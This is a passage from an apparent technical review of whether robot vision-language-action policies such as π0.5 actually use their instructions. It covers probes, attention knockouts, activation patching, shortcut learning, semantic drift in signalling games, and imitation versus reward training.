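| Full CounterAlign | 41% | 41% |

With moved objects, most of the gain came from the reward training, and the remaining three points could easily be chance, since each score comes from 100 trials. With changed tasks, the mismatched pairs account for about 60 per cent of the gain. They should help here, because they teach the policy that the same scene can require different actions. The policy still failed at 59 per cent of the changed tasks. CounterAlign also outperformed imitation on four real-robot tasks, raising success from 60 to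 85 per cent on one, but those trials changed the objects' positions and not the instructions.

Chen and colleagues kept the instruction and changed the scene. They made mirror images of the training scenes, so that the same sentence required a different movement. This raised π0.5's success with swapped positions from 36 to 59 per cent. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials, with the same number of demonstrations. In an early version, mirroring the Object scenes from front to back left them looking much the same to the camera, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. The policy had learned not to rely on the sentence alone, but it couldn't determine from the images which movement was required.

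Fang and colleagues instead amplify the influence of language while the robot runs. Their method computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

A value of $\omega$ above 1 gives the words more weight than the policy normally does. The method raised π0.5's success at the named task on LIBERO-CF from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent in its best version, which uses a separate policy trained without language for $a_{\text{uncond}}$. Completion of the usual task fell by more, from 60.9 to 36.2 per cent, so the arm often avoided the usual task without completing the named one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) warns that when a policy associates the words with an object's old location, stronger language conditioning need not bring the arm to the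 object's current position.

### A test that would justify the explanation

"It took the bowl because it was told to" is a claim about what the arm would have done if the person had asked for something else, or if the bowl had been somewhere else. A test of this claim needs the following:

1. At least four objects within reach, each of which the policy can pick up when a controller guides it there.
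2. Requests for every object from the same starting scene, including objects that training never paired with that scene, in wording that training didn't use.
3. The same requests after the objects have changed places, so that something else stands where the named object used to be.
4. A record of which object the arm goes for and where it takes it, separate from whether it completes the task.
5. A comparison policy trained on the same recordings without instructions, which should do no better than chance at matching the requests.

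Experimenters should set the pass mark before they begin. If they will accept an error rate of at most one in twenty, 59 independent trials without a wrong choice are enough for 95 per cent confidence, because a policy that erred more often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of making no wrong choices in 59 trials.

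## Evidence from inside the policy

When a robot arm reaches for the wrong object, its behaviour doesn't show whether the network lost the information in the request or kept it but acted on something else. To tell these apart, researchers look at the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between its inputs and its actions.

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something a person wants to know from this activity. Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, used a probe on an agent in BabyAI, a grid world with simple English instructions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box". The probe had to name the agent's current sub-goal from its hidden state, the memory it carries from one step to the next. They trained the probe and the agent together,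 minimising

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \beta \log p(y_t \mid h_t),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss for reward training, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $y_t$ is the correct sub-goal, and $\beta$ sets how much the probe's accuracy counts.

The second term changes the agent as well as the probe. To measure the change, the researchers froze this agent and an ordinary one, then trained a new probe on each one's recorded hidden states. The new probe was more accurate for the agent that had originally trained with a probe. That agent also behaved differently when the researchers gave one object an unfamiliar colour or type. The table gives the percentage of episodes each agent completed, with the ordinary agent first.

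| Instructions | Familiar objects | New colour | New type | New colour and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, "before" | 100 → 100 | 76 → 77 | 22 → 35 | 31 → 41 |
| Two objects, "before" or "after" | 100 → 100 | 67 → 68 | 12 → 25 | 14 → 40 |
| Two objects, some visited two or three times | 71 → 81 | 45 → 59 | 17 → 10 | 28 → 11 |
| Three objects | 98 → 98 | 48 → 54 | 7 → 24 | 13 → 33 |

Success mostly rose, but it fell for new types of object when the agent had to repeat visits. In those tasks, the agent often avoided the familiar object, as if it were not yet that object's turn, but never found the unfamiliar one. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. On the two easiest levels, van der Meer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained the probe on at most three steps per episode. The hidden states were harder to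 read than with constant probing, but success with new objects was slightly higher in five of six comparisons. Making an agent's state easier to read is therefore a separate effect from making the agent generalise better.

The labels also limit what this probe can reveal. A program derived each label from the instruction and a record of the objects the agent had visited, so the label is the object the agent should visit next. On familiar levels the agent nearly always went there, so the probe would have been equally accurate whether the hidden state represented the agent's own target or just the next item in the instruction. Only episodes in which the agent heads for the wrong object could distinguish these possibilities.

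### Encoded information and used information

A network encodes information if a probe can recover it from the network's activity, and uses that information if changing the activity that encodes it would change what the policy does. For example, a robot told to pick up a plate can encode "plate" perfectly but still pick up a bowl because it doesn't use that information.

In swap tests by Jiang, Cao and colleagues, robots mostly went for the scene's usual object whatever the instruction named. The researchers also probed two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after the developers trained the models on the tasks. The request had therefore not vanished from the activity they probed. But a network could easily pass this test, because the researchers trained the probes on activity at the positions of the instruction's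 own words, where it would be enough to carry the word "plate" forward from the input.

The probes also remained as accurate as before despite a large change in how the network organised this information. Before training on the tasks, π0.5's representations of instructions clustered by the object named in the instruction. Afterwards, those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. Jiang, Cao and colleagues report that Grant, Zhao and Wang likewise found that probes could recover the category of a prompt in π0.5 even when the prompt had little effect on behaviour.

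Attention measurements show where a network gathers information. VLAs are transformers, networks that pass tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, token $i$ takes in a weighted sum of information from other tokens,

$$\sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is what token $j$ offers and $A_{ij}$ is the attention that $i$ pays to it. By a measure that combines the two, instruction tokens supplied 26 to 28 per cent of what π0.5's action tokens took in on LIBERO, and about 10 per cent on a real robot. A small share need not mean a small influence, because a single word can settle which of six objects the arm should take. Attention weights also don't show what later layers do with the information.

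Causal interventions directly test whether a policy uses its instruction. In an attention knockout, the experimenter sets chosen attention weights $A_{ij}$ to zero, so that one group of tokens cannot take in information from another, and then observes how the robot arm behaves. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this to π0.5 and OpenVLA in *VLA-Trace*. Stopping the action tokens from attending to any text barely affected π0.5 on three of the four LIBERO suites, but reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero on all four.

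Blocking attention from OpenVLA's action tokens to its text tokens does not show whether the policy depends on the meaning of its instruction, because it can also remove information about the scene. The text tokens come after the image tokens and can attend to them. When Shi and colleagues instead blocked attention from the action tokens to the image, OpenVLA still succeeded in 44 per cent of trials on the Spatial suite, presumably because the text tokens had already gathered information about the scene.

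### From a word to a place

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, used it to separate information about which object to take from information about where to reach. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. In a second run, the objects are swapped and the instruction asks for the banana, so the correct reach is again to the left. The experimenters copy some activity from the second run into the first. If that activity encodes which object to take, the arm should now go right, to the banana in the first scene, but if it encodes where to reach, the arm should still go left.

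Copying the activity at the noun in early layers sent the arm right. Copying activity from the text in later layers left the arm's direction almost unchanged, although it strongly redirected the arm in other comparisons where the two runs had targets in different places. The three models tested, MolmoAct2, MolmoBot and π0.5, seem to combine the word with the image to work out a location. The part that generates movements then receives mainly that location, through a band of one to three layers.

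Someone reading the instruction would imagine roughly this process. The models also used the current layout in these scenes. When the researchers kept the instruction the same but copied in activity from a run with the objects swapped, the arm's path changed, which wouldn't happen if the arm always went to one remembered place. But some policies go wrong in the step from word to place, and even an accurate probe for the word "apple" could not reveal that mistake.

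### Two shortcuts in six robot models

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* compares where six VLAs go when the familiar place and the correct place differ. A reach counts only if the first object the gripper closes on is the requested one. One test kept five LIBERO scenes unchanged but asked for a different object in each. Each requested object stood somewhere other than its place in training, so the arm could go to the place of the scene's old task, the requested object's old place, or the object itself. The table shows where the gripper first closed, as a percentage of 100 trials for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA and 200 for the others.

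| Policy | Place of the scene's old task | Requested object's old place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly used a scene shortcut, moving to the location of the scene's old task. The π family used an instruction shortcut. The new words changed where these arms went, but the arms went to where the named object used to be.

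π0 never reached for the requested object in 200 trials, yet it would have passed every trial of a swap test that checked only whether the arm's destination changed when the instruction changed. A policy can therefore respond to every change of instruction without pursuing what the words describe. The learned objective that best predicts π0's behaviour in these scenes is "go to where the named object used to be", which no reader would infer from the instruction.

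These results differ from those of Jiang, Cao and colleagues, who found that π0.5 mostly went for the scene's usual object. Training placed each requested object in one of only two positions, so an arm that goes to where the newly requested object was in training will often find the scene's usual object there. This overlap could explain part of the difference. The two groups may also have tested differently trained versions of the model.

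In a second test, the researchers kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. π0.5 went to the requested object's old position in 121 of 200 trials and reached the object in its new position in 42. The other five policies closed the gripper at the old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the requested object.

π0.5 also differed in its attention. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention that the bottle's name paid to the bottle's new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent. Averaged over nine moved objects, attention from an object's name to the object was 6.4 times the average for the image, and only 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In the four other policies measured, the object's own name paid it between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. Someone who saw only π0.5's attention would probably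 predict that the arm was about to go to the bottle, but in most trials with moved objects it went elsewhere.

Attention did not follow every object equally well. Jiang, Cao and colleagues illustrate their finding with an example in which the instruction changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but π0.5's attention stays on the tomato sauce. That example may not be typical, because *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also reports little preference for the named object when that object is BBQ sauce.

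### Two routes from instruction to action

The location information in π0.5's attention might not affect the arm's movement, or it might affect it less than something else does. To find out which, the researchers blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the action.

The first route from instruction to movement goes through the image. The network divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a token. These image tokens attend to the instruction. If the instruction is to pick up the milk and put it in a basket, the token for a patch that shows the milk can take in information from the word "milk" and become distinguishable from the other image tokens. The action tokens, from which the network produces movements, then attend to the image tokens and take in the position of that patch, so the movement depends on where the milk is now.

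On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens, and no image patch has to match the word. During training, the milk the robot had to fetch was always in the same place, so the network could learn to connect the word "milk" with reaching there. Both routes led to the same movement, and nothing in training favored one over the other.

Each cut is an attention knockout that leaves the images and text unchanged. One stops the image tokens from attending to the instruction, which cuts the route through the image. The other stops the action tokens from attending to it, which cuts the direct route. If π0.5 uses the location information, cutting the route through the image should make the arm reach the moved object less often. Otherwise, it should make no difference. If the direct route pulls the arm away from the object, cutting that route should make the arm reach it more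 often. The table gives counts out of 200 trials with moved objects.

| Blocked route | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of reaches is conservative because the researchers excluded two of the five tasks. In those two, the moved object stood where training had placed some other target, so a reach toward it might have been another shortcut. The count of completions includes all five tasks, which is why there could be 81 completions but only 64 reaches.

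π0.5 therefore does use what it sees, but the direct route usually overrides it. The extra reaches after the direct cut depend on the image, because they almost disappear when both routes are blocked. With both blocked, the instruction can't affect the action at all, yet the arm still went to the old place in 86 trials. Some of the pull must therefore come from the familiar scene and not from the words. When the objects were in their original places, π0.5 still reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not have revealed that this route was causing errors.

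Another experiment supports the idea that the direct route carries a remembered location. In a task with orange juice, the researchers let the image tokens attend to the original instruction but gave the action tokens an instruction for a different object. In 16 of 50 trials, the gripper first closed where that other object had stood in training. It never did so when the action tokens received the original instruction or no instruction.

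By the conservative count, neither cut made π0 reach the moved objects. Its attention doesn't follow a moved object, so removing the direct route leaves no accurate route to replace it. π0 and π0.5 look similar when they go to an object's old location, but π0 seems unable to locate the named object in the new layout, while π0.5 often locates it without going there.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

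π0.5 produces its movements by starting with random numbers and refining them in ten steps. Let $v$ be the change that the network proposes at one of these steps. The correction, called Pathway-Separated Guidance, computes two further proposals: $v_{\text{no image route}}$, in which tokens from the main camera cannot attend to the names in the instruction, and $v_{\text{no direct route}}$, in which the action tokens cannot attend to the instruction. It then uses

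$$\tilde v = v + a\,(v - v_{\text{no image route}}) - b\,(v - v_{\text{no direct route}}),$$

with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. The first difference estimates the effect of the route through the image, which the method amplifies. The second estimates the effect of the direct route, which it removes. The method needs no further training and doesn't supply the object's position.

Over 500 trials with moved objects from the Object suite, the correction raised the rate of reaching the target from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. Reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50, but the arm never reached the BBQ sauce, because its name did not direct attention to the right patches. The same method had almost no effect on π0. These exceptions would be expected if the correction works by strengthening information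 the network already has.

Strengthening the whole instruction can make the shortcut worse. The researchers applied the method of Fang and colleagues, which exaggerates the difference between acting with and without the instruction. The policy then reached for a moved can of alphabet soup 5 times out of 50, down from 21. Most of the time the gripper closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

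How far the target has moved also matters. In another set of scenes, π0.5 reached every target that the researchers had moved by less than 20 centimetres, but only 24 per cent of those moved by more than 30. The correction raised the second figure to 50 per cent. A reader therefore can't predict π0.5's behaviour from one simple goal, and would need to know whether the instruction or the target's old position will have the stronger influence in a particular scene.

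### Where visual shortcuts enter

Scene shortcuts may begin earlier in the network. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained VLAs on two tasks filmed from different camera positions, then exchanged the camera positions in testing. A policy could now follow either the instruction or the viewpoint. To measure which one the network favoured without running the robot, they averaged its final-layer activity at the action tokens, $h$, and compared it with the typical activity for the instructed task, $c_{\text{task}}$, and for the task that went with the viewpoint, $c_{\text{cue}}$:

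$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}.$$

A positive "action margin" means that the activity is closer to the task suggested by the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot attempted the wrong task.

The researchers then blocked attention to one type of input in one layer at a time and recomputed $m$. In the models they examined, information from the image shifted the activity towards the wrong task in early layers. In some models, information from the instruction shifted it back in later layers. This correction was strongest in SmolVLA, which never took the viewpoint shortcut, and weak or reversed in models that often did. Versions of SmolVLA built on other vision-language models behaved quite differently after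 training on the same recordings, so the data alone don't determine whether a policy learns a shortcut.

SmolVLA succeeded here, but it doesn't always follow instructions. When *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested it with changed requests, it went to the location of the scene's old task in 167 of 200 trials. Those tests used a released version of the model, whereas Gerigk and colleagues trained their own on the two camera tasks. The cues also differed, so resistance to one shortcut may not carry over to another.

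Gerigk and colleagues propose a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, a classifier tries to identify the task from the image tokens alone. Training updates the classifier to make it more accurate, and updates the parameters that produce the image tokens to make it less accurate. This is almost the reverse of the BabyAI experiment, in which training made the sub-goal easier for a classifier to read. The researchers aim to keep changing how the network represents task information in the image, so that the instruction becomes the more dependable cue, but they don't expect to remove all of that information. They report that this made policies more robust in simulation and on real robots, and often eliminated the visual shortcut. It may do less for the π family's instruction shortcut, since an arm that responds to the word "milk" by reaching for the milk's old place is already relying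 on language.

### Goals that extend over many steps

Most of these experiments examine a single early choice. Swann and colleagues patched activity only at the first moment of a task, using 13 pairs of objects in two positions. Gerigk and colleagues computed the action margin from the first images of each recording. The route-blocking experiments recorded where the gripper first closed, in tasks that required moving one object.

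Swann and colleagues trained a version of MolmoBot that kept only the three connections patching had identified, out of 36 between its vision-language model and the part that generates movements. This version succeeded in 46.7 per cent of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9 per cent for the original. Those three connections are enough for grasping and placing as well as for the first reach, but the result doesn't show what information passes through them once the object is in the gripper.

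Knockouts on longer tasks are hard to interpret. When Shi and colleagues blocked π0.5's action tokens from accessing any text, success on the Long suite, where tasks have several stages, fell from 93.5 to 39.0 per cent. Blocking only the instruction's own tokens lowered success by 1.3 points, apparently averaged over all four suites. Most of the fall on the Long suite therefore seems to come from blocking the other two text tokens, a start marker and a line break. These have no meaning for a reader but may store information from the rest of the input, so the fall may not show that the policy needs direct access to the instruction to determine the next stage. With Pathway-Separated Guidance, which removes the instruction's direct effect on the arm's motion but not on the gripper's, success on that suite was still 90.0 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent without it.

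Even a complete account of one choice would not show that a policy has a lasting goal. The BabyAI agent has a memory that researchers can probe for the agent's current place in a sequence. π0.5, as tested here, plans ten actions from the current images and the instruction, carries out five, and plans again without any memory of the previous plan. If it pursues a goal over a whole task, it has to arrive at that goal again each time it plans. To test this, researchers would have to intervene at many points in the same task and check whether the arm keeps returning to the same goal.

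A probe also needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of a goal before they can look for it. Van der Meer and colleagues could take their labels from the instruction. For a goal the instruction doesn't mention, such as finishing quickly even if that damages the bowl, researchers would have to guess the goal and then find situations in which it changes what the arm does.

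## Imitation training and reward training compared

A robot arm is more likely to learn a goal such as finishing quickly from reward training than from imitation. Reward training usually favours an arm that works fast, while an arm trained by imitation learns to work at its demonstrators' pace.

Imitation training connects words to what people did when given those words. The policy can pick up unstated preferences, such as handling bowls gently, but it can also copy anything else the demonstrations have in common. Liu and colleagues, for example, generated demonstrations with a motion planner, and the recordings contained idle steps. OpenVLA policies trained on these recordings often got stuck in the middle of a task. Deleting the smallest movements, about a third of all recorded actions, greatly reduced the problem. Robot arms that reach for an object's old location have also copied a pattern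 in their demonstrations, but one that is harder to notice.

Reward training can break such habits. If the reward depends on which object the arm took, an arm that takes the bowl when someone asks for the plate earns nothing. The developer also doesn't need a demonstration for every request, because a simulator can pair a scene with any instruction whose completion it can score. The drawback is that training strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including behavior the developer didn't intend.

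Reward training also can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. An arm that reaches for the plate in one attempt out of twenty will sometimes earn a reward for it and can improve, but an arm that never does has nothing to learn from. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, started reward training in a simulator from a policy that had imitated only a few dozen demonstrations on a real robot. After more than three million steps, that policy still hardly ever succeeded. A policy that had also imitated simulated demonstrations learned efficiently. Most comparisons of the two methods are therefore between imitation alone and imitation followed by reward training.

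### How words can reverse their meaning

Reward training can undo what imitation taught a policy about words. In semantic drift, the words in an agent's instructions come to produce actions that differ from their ordinary meaning. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) analysed this in a two-player game in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who sees only the message, presses one of two buttons. Both players earn a reward if the executor presses red for a triangle or blue for a square, whatever the message was.

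Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the button that pays, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor presses the button named. The probability of a reward is

$$\theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E).$$

The second term is the case in which the instructor names the wrong button and the executor presses the other one, so that the two errors cancel. If both players learn by small steps in the direction that raises the reward, then apart from a constant that affects only the speed,

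$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \tfrac12, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \theta_I - \tfrac12.$$

Adding these equations shows that $\theta_I + \theta_E - 1$ moves exponentially away from 0 in whichever direction it starts. Subtracting them shows that the difference between the two probabilities shrinks. If the starting values sum to more than 1, both probabilities rise to 1 and the words keep their meaning. If they sum to less than 1, both fall to 0 and "push red" comes to mean "push blue".

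Suppose the executor starts with a fair grasp of the words, at $\theta_E = 0.6$, but the instructor usually names the wrong button, at $\theta_I = 0.3$. The sum is 0.9, and the solution is

$$\theta_I = \tfrac12 - 0.05e^{t} - 0.15e^{-t}, \qquad \theta_E = \tfrac12 - 0.05e^{t} + 0.15e^{-t}.$$

| Training time $t$ | Instructor names the button that pays | Executor presses the button named | Chance of a reward |
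|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 46% |
| 0.55 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 31% | 60% |
| 2 | 11% | 15% | 77% |
| 2.33 and later | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At first the instructor improves slightly, because the executor mostly follows its instructions. But the executor learns faster that pressing the named button usually brings no reward. Once it presses the other button more often than not, the instructor gets more reward by naming the wrong one, and each player's error then reinforces the other's. Rewards rise steadily throughout, but an observer who predicted the button from the message would be right 60 per cent of the time at the start and never at the end.

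The same executor would have kept the ordinary meanings if its instructor had started at 0.45 instead of 0.3, because the sum would then have been 1.05. So testing the executor's understanding of words before training would not have predicted the reversal.

Jacob and colleagues prove that adding a second game prevents it. In the second game the buttons swap, so blue is rewarded after a triangle and red after a square. Each game has its own instructor, but they share one executor. Both instructors start with the same habits, so if the first names the rewarded button 30 per cent of the time, the second names it 70 per cent of the time, and their effects on the executor initially cancel. If the executor presses the named button more than half the time, each instructor then learns to name the rewarded button, and the executor learns to follow the instructions every time. The proof depends on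 the two games being exact opposites and on each player having only one parameter, a setup that, as Jacob and colleagues note, already builds in the assumption that different messages call for different actions.

### Drift in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues then looked for drift in the agent that Hu and colleagues had built for the strategy game MiniRTS. The agent has an instructor that writes instructions and an executor that carries them out. Jacob and colleagues started with versions of both that had learned to imitate human players, and trained them together with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common human instructions, so its sentences stayed well formed and only the actions they led to could change.

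The researchers created several tasks by changing which units are strong against which. For example, one version might make dragons invulnerable to archers. Each version had its own instructor, and all shared one executor. The table gives win rates, in per cent, under the original rules against a set of programmed opponents. For the last column, the researchers replaced the instructor with the one trained only to imitate people, which still used words as people do.

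| Training | With its own instructor | With the imitation-trained instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Rewards, one version of the game | 65.7 | 48.4 |
| Rewards, one version, three times as many games | 86.9 | 59.2 |
| Rewards, three versions | 76.5 | 60.7 |
| Rewards, three versions, three times as many games | 90.6 | 67.2 |

The executor trained on three versions played as many games in each as the other executor played in its single version, so it had three times the total experience. To match that total, it should be compared with the executor that played one version for three times as long. With its own instructor, that single-version executor won 86.9 per cent of games, compared with 76.5 per cent for the three-version executor. With the unfamiliar instructor, it won 59.2 per cent, compared with 60.7. The two executors therefore rank in opposite orders on success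 and on faithfulness to the words. The unfamiliar instructor, which was trained by imitation, is also a weaker strategist, so changed meanings can explain only part of each executor's drop in win rate.

In a more direct test, Jacob and colleagues instructed the executors to build or train a named unit and recorded which units they produced. For each named unit, the researchers calculated the probability that the executor produced each other type, then added up these probabilities. The total was 2.98 after training on one version and 1.98 after training on three. If the total covers six unit types (peasants and the five kinds of fighter), an executor trained on one version produced the wrong unit about half the time, and one trained on three versions about a third of the time. The researchers give no total for the executor before reward training, so some of these errors may be left over from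 imitation.

"Swordman" shifted in meaning more than the other names, which the researchers attribute to the rules of the game. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor that misreads "build swordman" and produces spearmen does unexpectedly well. A person could have guessed in advance which word was at risk by knowing the reward, but not from the instruction alone.

After reward training, the executor still responded to its instructions, even though some of them no longer produced what they described. With the imitation-trained instructor, it won 48.4 per cent of its games after reward training on one version of the game, compared with 30.3 per cent before. In one unfamiliar version, the executor trained on three others won 88.3 per cent with an instructor suited to that version but only 33.2 per cent with an instructor that chose at random.

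### Who writes the instruction and what earns the reward

In both experiments, the agent wrote its own instructions, and its reward never depended on what they said. When a person instructs a robot, the reward can depend on the instructions. In the signalling game, rewarding the executor for pressing whichever button the message names would fix $\theta_I$ at 1, because the named button would always be the one that earns the reward. The executor's probability of obeying would then rise steadily to 1 from any starting point. The results of Jacob and colleagues therefore don't show that reward training would cause drift in a robot whose reward depends on a person's instructions.

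A human instructor alone does not ensure that the executor learns to follow instructions. Suppose that people usually ask for swordmen when spearmen would win, and the executor still earns its reward only for winning. Then $\theta_I$ stays below one half, and by the same equations the executor learns to do something other than what they ask.

Another way to preserve meanings is to limit how far the reward can change a network's language. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) took a speaker already trained to write captions and rewarded it when a listener used its description to pick the correct one of two pictures. Updating the whole speaker with this reward could make it lose general language ability, so they added a penalty for moving away from the original captioning model. They also tried a fixed listener, expecting the language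 to drift less than with a listener that learned alongside the speaker and could adapt to its odd usage.

In their own method, Lazaridou and colleagues freeze the captioning model, sample 20 captions from it, and use the reward only to train a second component that chooses among them. They report that agents trained this way communicated with people better than the alternatives did. The captions still come from a model of ordinary English, although the second component could learn to favour a slightly inaccurate caption that helps the listener. Researchers who train robots use similar penalties, mostly to make training faster.

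### Robots rewarded for carrying out the instruction

In the simulated pick-and-place tasks of Liu and colleagues, the reward does depend on the instruction, because the arm earns most of it for putting the correct object on the correct receptacle. They trained one version of OpenVLA to imitate 16,000 demonstrations, a number beyond which more data had not helped. They trained another to imitate 140 demonstrations and then trained it on reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm. The table gives averages over three random seeds for the ordinary task and all seven tests of language and objects, with imitation first in each cell. The first measure, which Liu and colleagues call grasp accuracy, appears to be the share of trials in which the arm grasped the requested object.

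| Test | Grasped the object (%) | Completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 92.2 / 97.4 | 78.1 / 93.8 |
| New object | 81.8 / 87.5 | 45.3 / 71.4 |
| New receptacle | 84.4 / 91.1 | 61.5 / 75.0 |
| New wording | 88.5 / 96.9 | 67.2 / 89.1 |
| Extra receptacle on the table | 88.0 / 94.8 | 67.2 / 81.2 |
| Two familiar objects | 79.7 / 82.3 | 61.5 / 75.0 |
| Two new objects | 65.6 / 75.0 | 29.7 / 57.8 |
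| Two new receptacles | 86.5 / 88.5 | 45.8 / 59.9 |

Reward training led to more completed tasks in every test, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it "substantially improves semantic grounding". But most of these tests don't require the arm to use the instruction. With one object and one receptacle on the table, the arm could put the object on the receptacle without using the instruction at all. It could also pass the test with an extra receptacle this way, because the target was still the yellow plate used throughout training. Only the tests in the last three rows require the arm to make a choice based on the instruction.

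When there were two familiar objects, reward training raised completion by 13.5 percentage points but grasps of the requested object by only 2.6. The chance of completing a task is the chance of grasping the requested object multiplied by the chance of finishing after that grasp:

$$0.615 = 0.797 \times 0.77, \qquad 0.750 = 0.823 \times 0.91.$$

On a logarithmic scale, about one sixth of the improvement comes from the grasp and the rest from what happened afterwards. Even that sixth may come from better grasping rather than better choices, since the arm trained with rewards also grasped more reliably when there was only one object. With a second object present, the arm trained by imitation grasped the right one at 86 per cent of its single-object rate, and the arm trained with rewards did so at 84 per cent of its own. If the second object didn't make grasping itself harder, these percentages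 estimate how often each arm chose correctly, and they are nearly equal.

With two new objects, the same calculation gives 80 per cent for imitation and 86 per cent for reward training. Reward training may have a real advantage here, but the grasp rates varied between seeds by 3 to 5 points. Reward training also did somewhat better with two new receptacles. After a grasp, the imitation-trained arm finished 73 per cent of tasks with one new receptacle and 53 per cent with two, while the reward-trained arm finished 82 and 68 per cent. Having to choose between receptacles therefore lowered the completion rate by about 20 points for imitation and about 15 for reward training. Success rates don't show whether the arm missed the right receptacle or went to the wrong one.

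Reward training made the most difference in tests unrelated to language. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, it completed 79.7 per cent of tasks after reward training and 33.9 per cent after imitation training. When the object jumped to a new position mid-task, the figures were 74.5 and 28.6 per cent. In the recordings, an imitation-trained arm kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. Its demonstrations came from a planner that rarely failed, so they included few examples of how to recover. An arm that learned by trial and error had made many such mistakes and learned to correct them.

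Each training scene contained only one object and the yellow plate, so neither arm had needed the instruction to choose between objects. The information-theoretic bound for these scenes was therefore close to zero. Yet both arms took the requested object far more often than the 50% expected by chance. They had probably kept this ability from OpenVLA's earlier training on varied robot data. How well a policy follows instructions after imitation or reward training can therefore depend heavily on its earlier training.

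### Replications and mixtures of the two methods

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this comparison and tried combining the two methods. One combination adds a penalty to the usual loss for reward training:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_o\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right].$$

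Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a policy trained by imitation, $o$ includes the image and the instruction, and KL measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\beta$ starts at 0.6 and falls to zero after 300,000 steps. Another combination replaces the penalty with continued imitation of the demonstrations. Success rates are percentages, averaged over the tests in each group.

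| Training | Same conditions as training | Language and objects | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82 | 60 | 46 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75 | 62 | 67 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92 | 75 | 82 |
| PPO starting from the imitation policy, 1 million steps | 87 | 69 | 51 |
| PPO with the penalty, 1 million steps | 93 | 76 | 79 |
| PPO with continued imitation, 1 million steps | 91 | 73 | 74 |

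The main result held up, but the gap on the seven language tests was smaller. Imitation averaged 54 per cent and PPO 73 per cent in Liu and colleagues' results, a gap of 19 points, compared with 15 in the second study. PPO scored about the same in both studies, but imitation did better in the second, even though it used only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early. Some of imitation's apparent weakness therefore comes from how Liu and colleagues ran it.

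Reward training also improved execution sooner than language scores. After a million steps, PPO was 21 points ahead of imitation on execution but only 2 points ahead on the language tests. We would expect this if the arm first learns to move more reliably. The language scores then rose by 13 points over the next million steps, but the average doesn't show how much of this came from the three tests that require the arm to choose based on words.

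PPO reached nearly the same scores in half the time with either form of guidance. Poyarkov and colleagues ran each configuration with only one or two training seeds, so small differences mean little. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), PPO averaged 52 per cent over all the unfamiliar conditions, 12 points below PPO with no penalty at the same stage. It is hard to see why a slight pull towards a competent policy would do so much harm, so the result may reflect variation between training runs.

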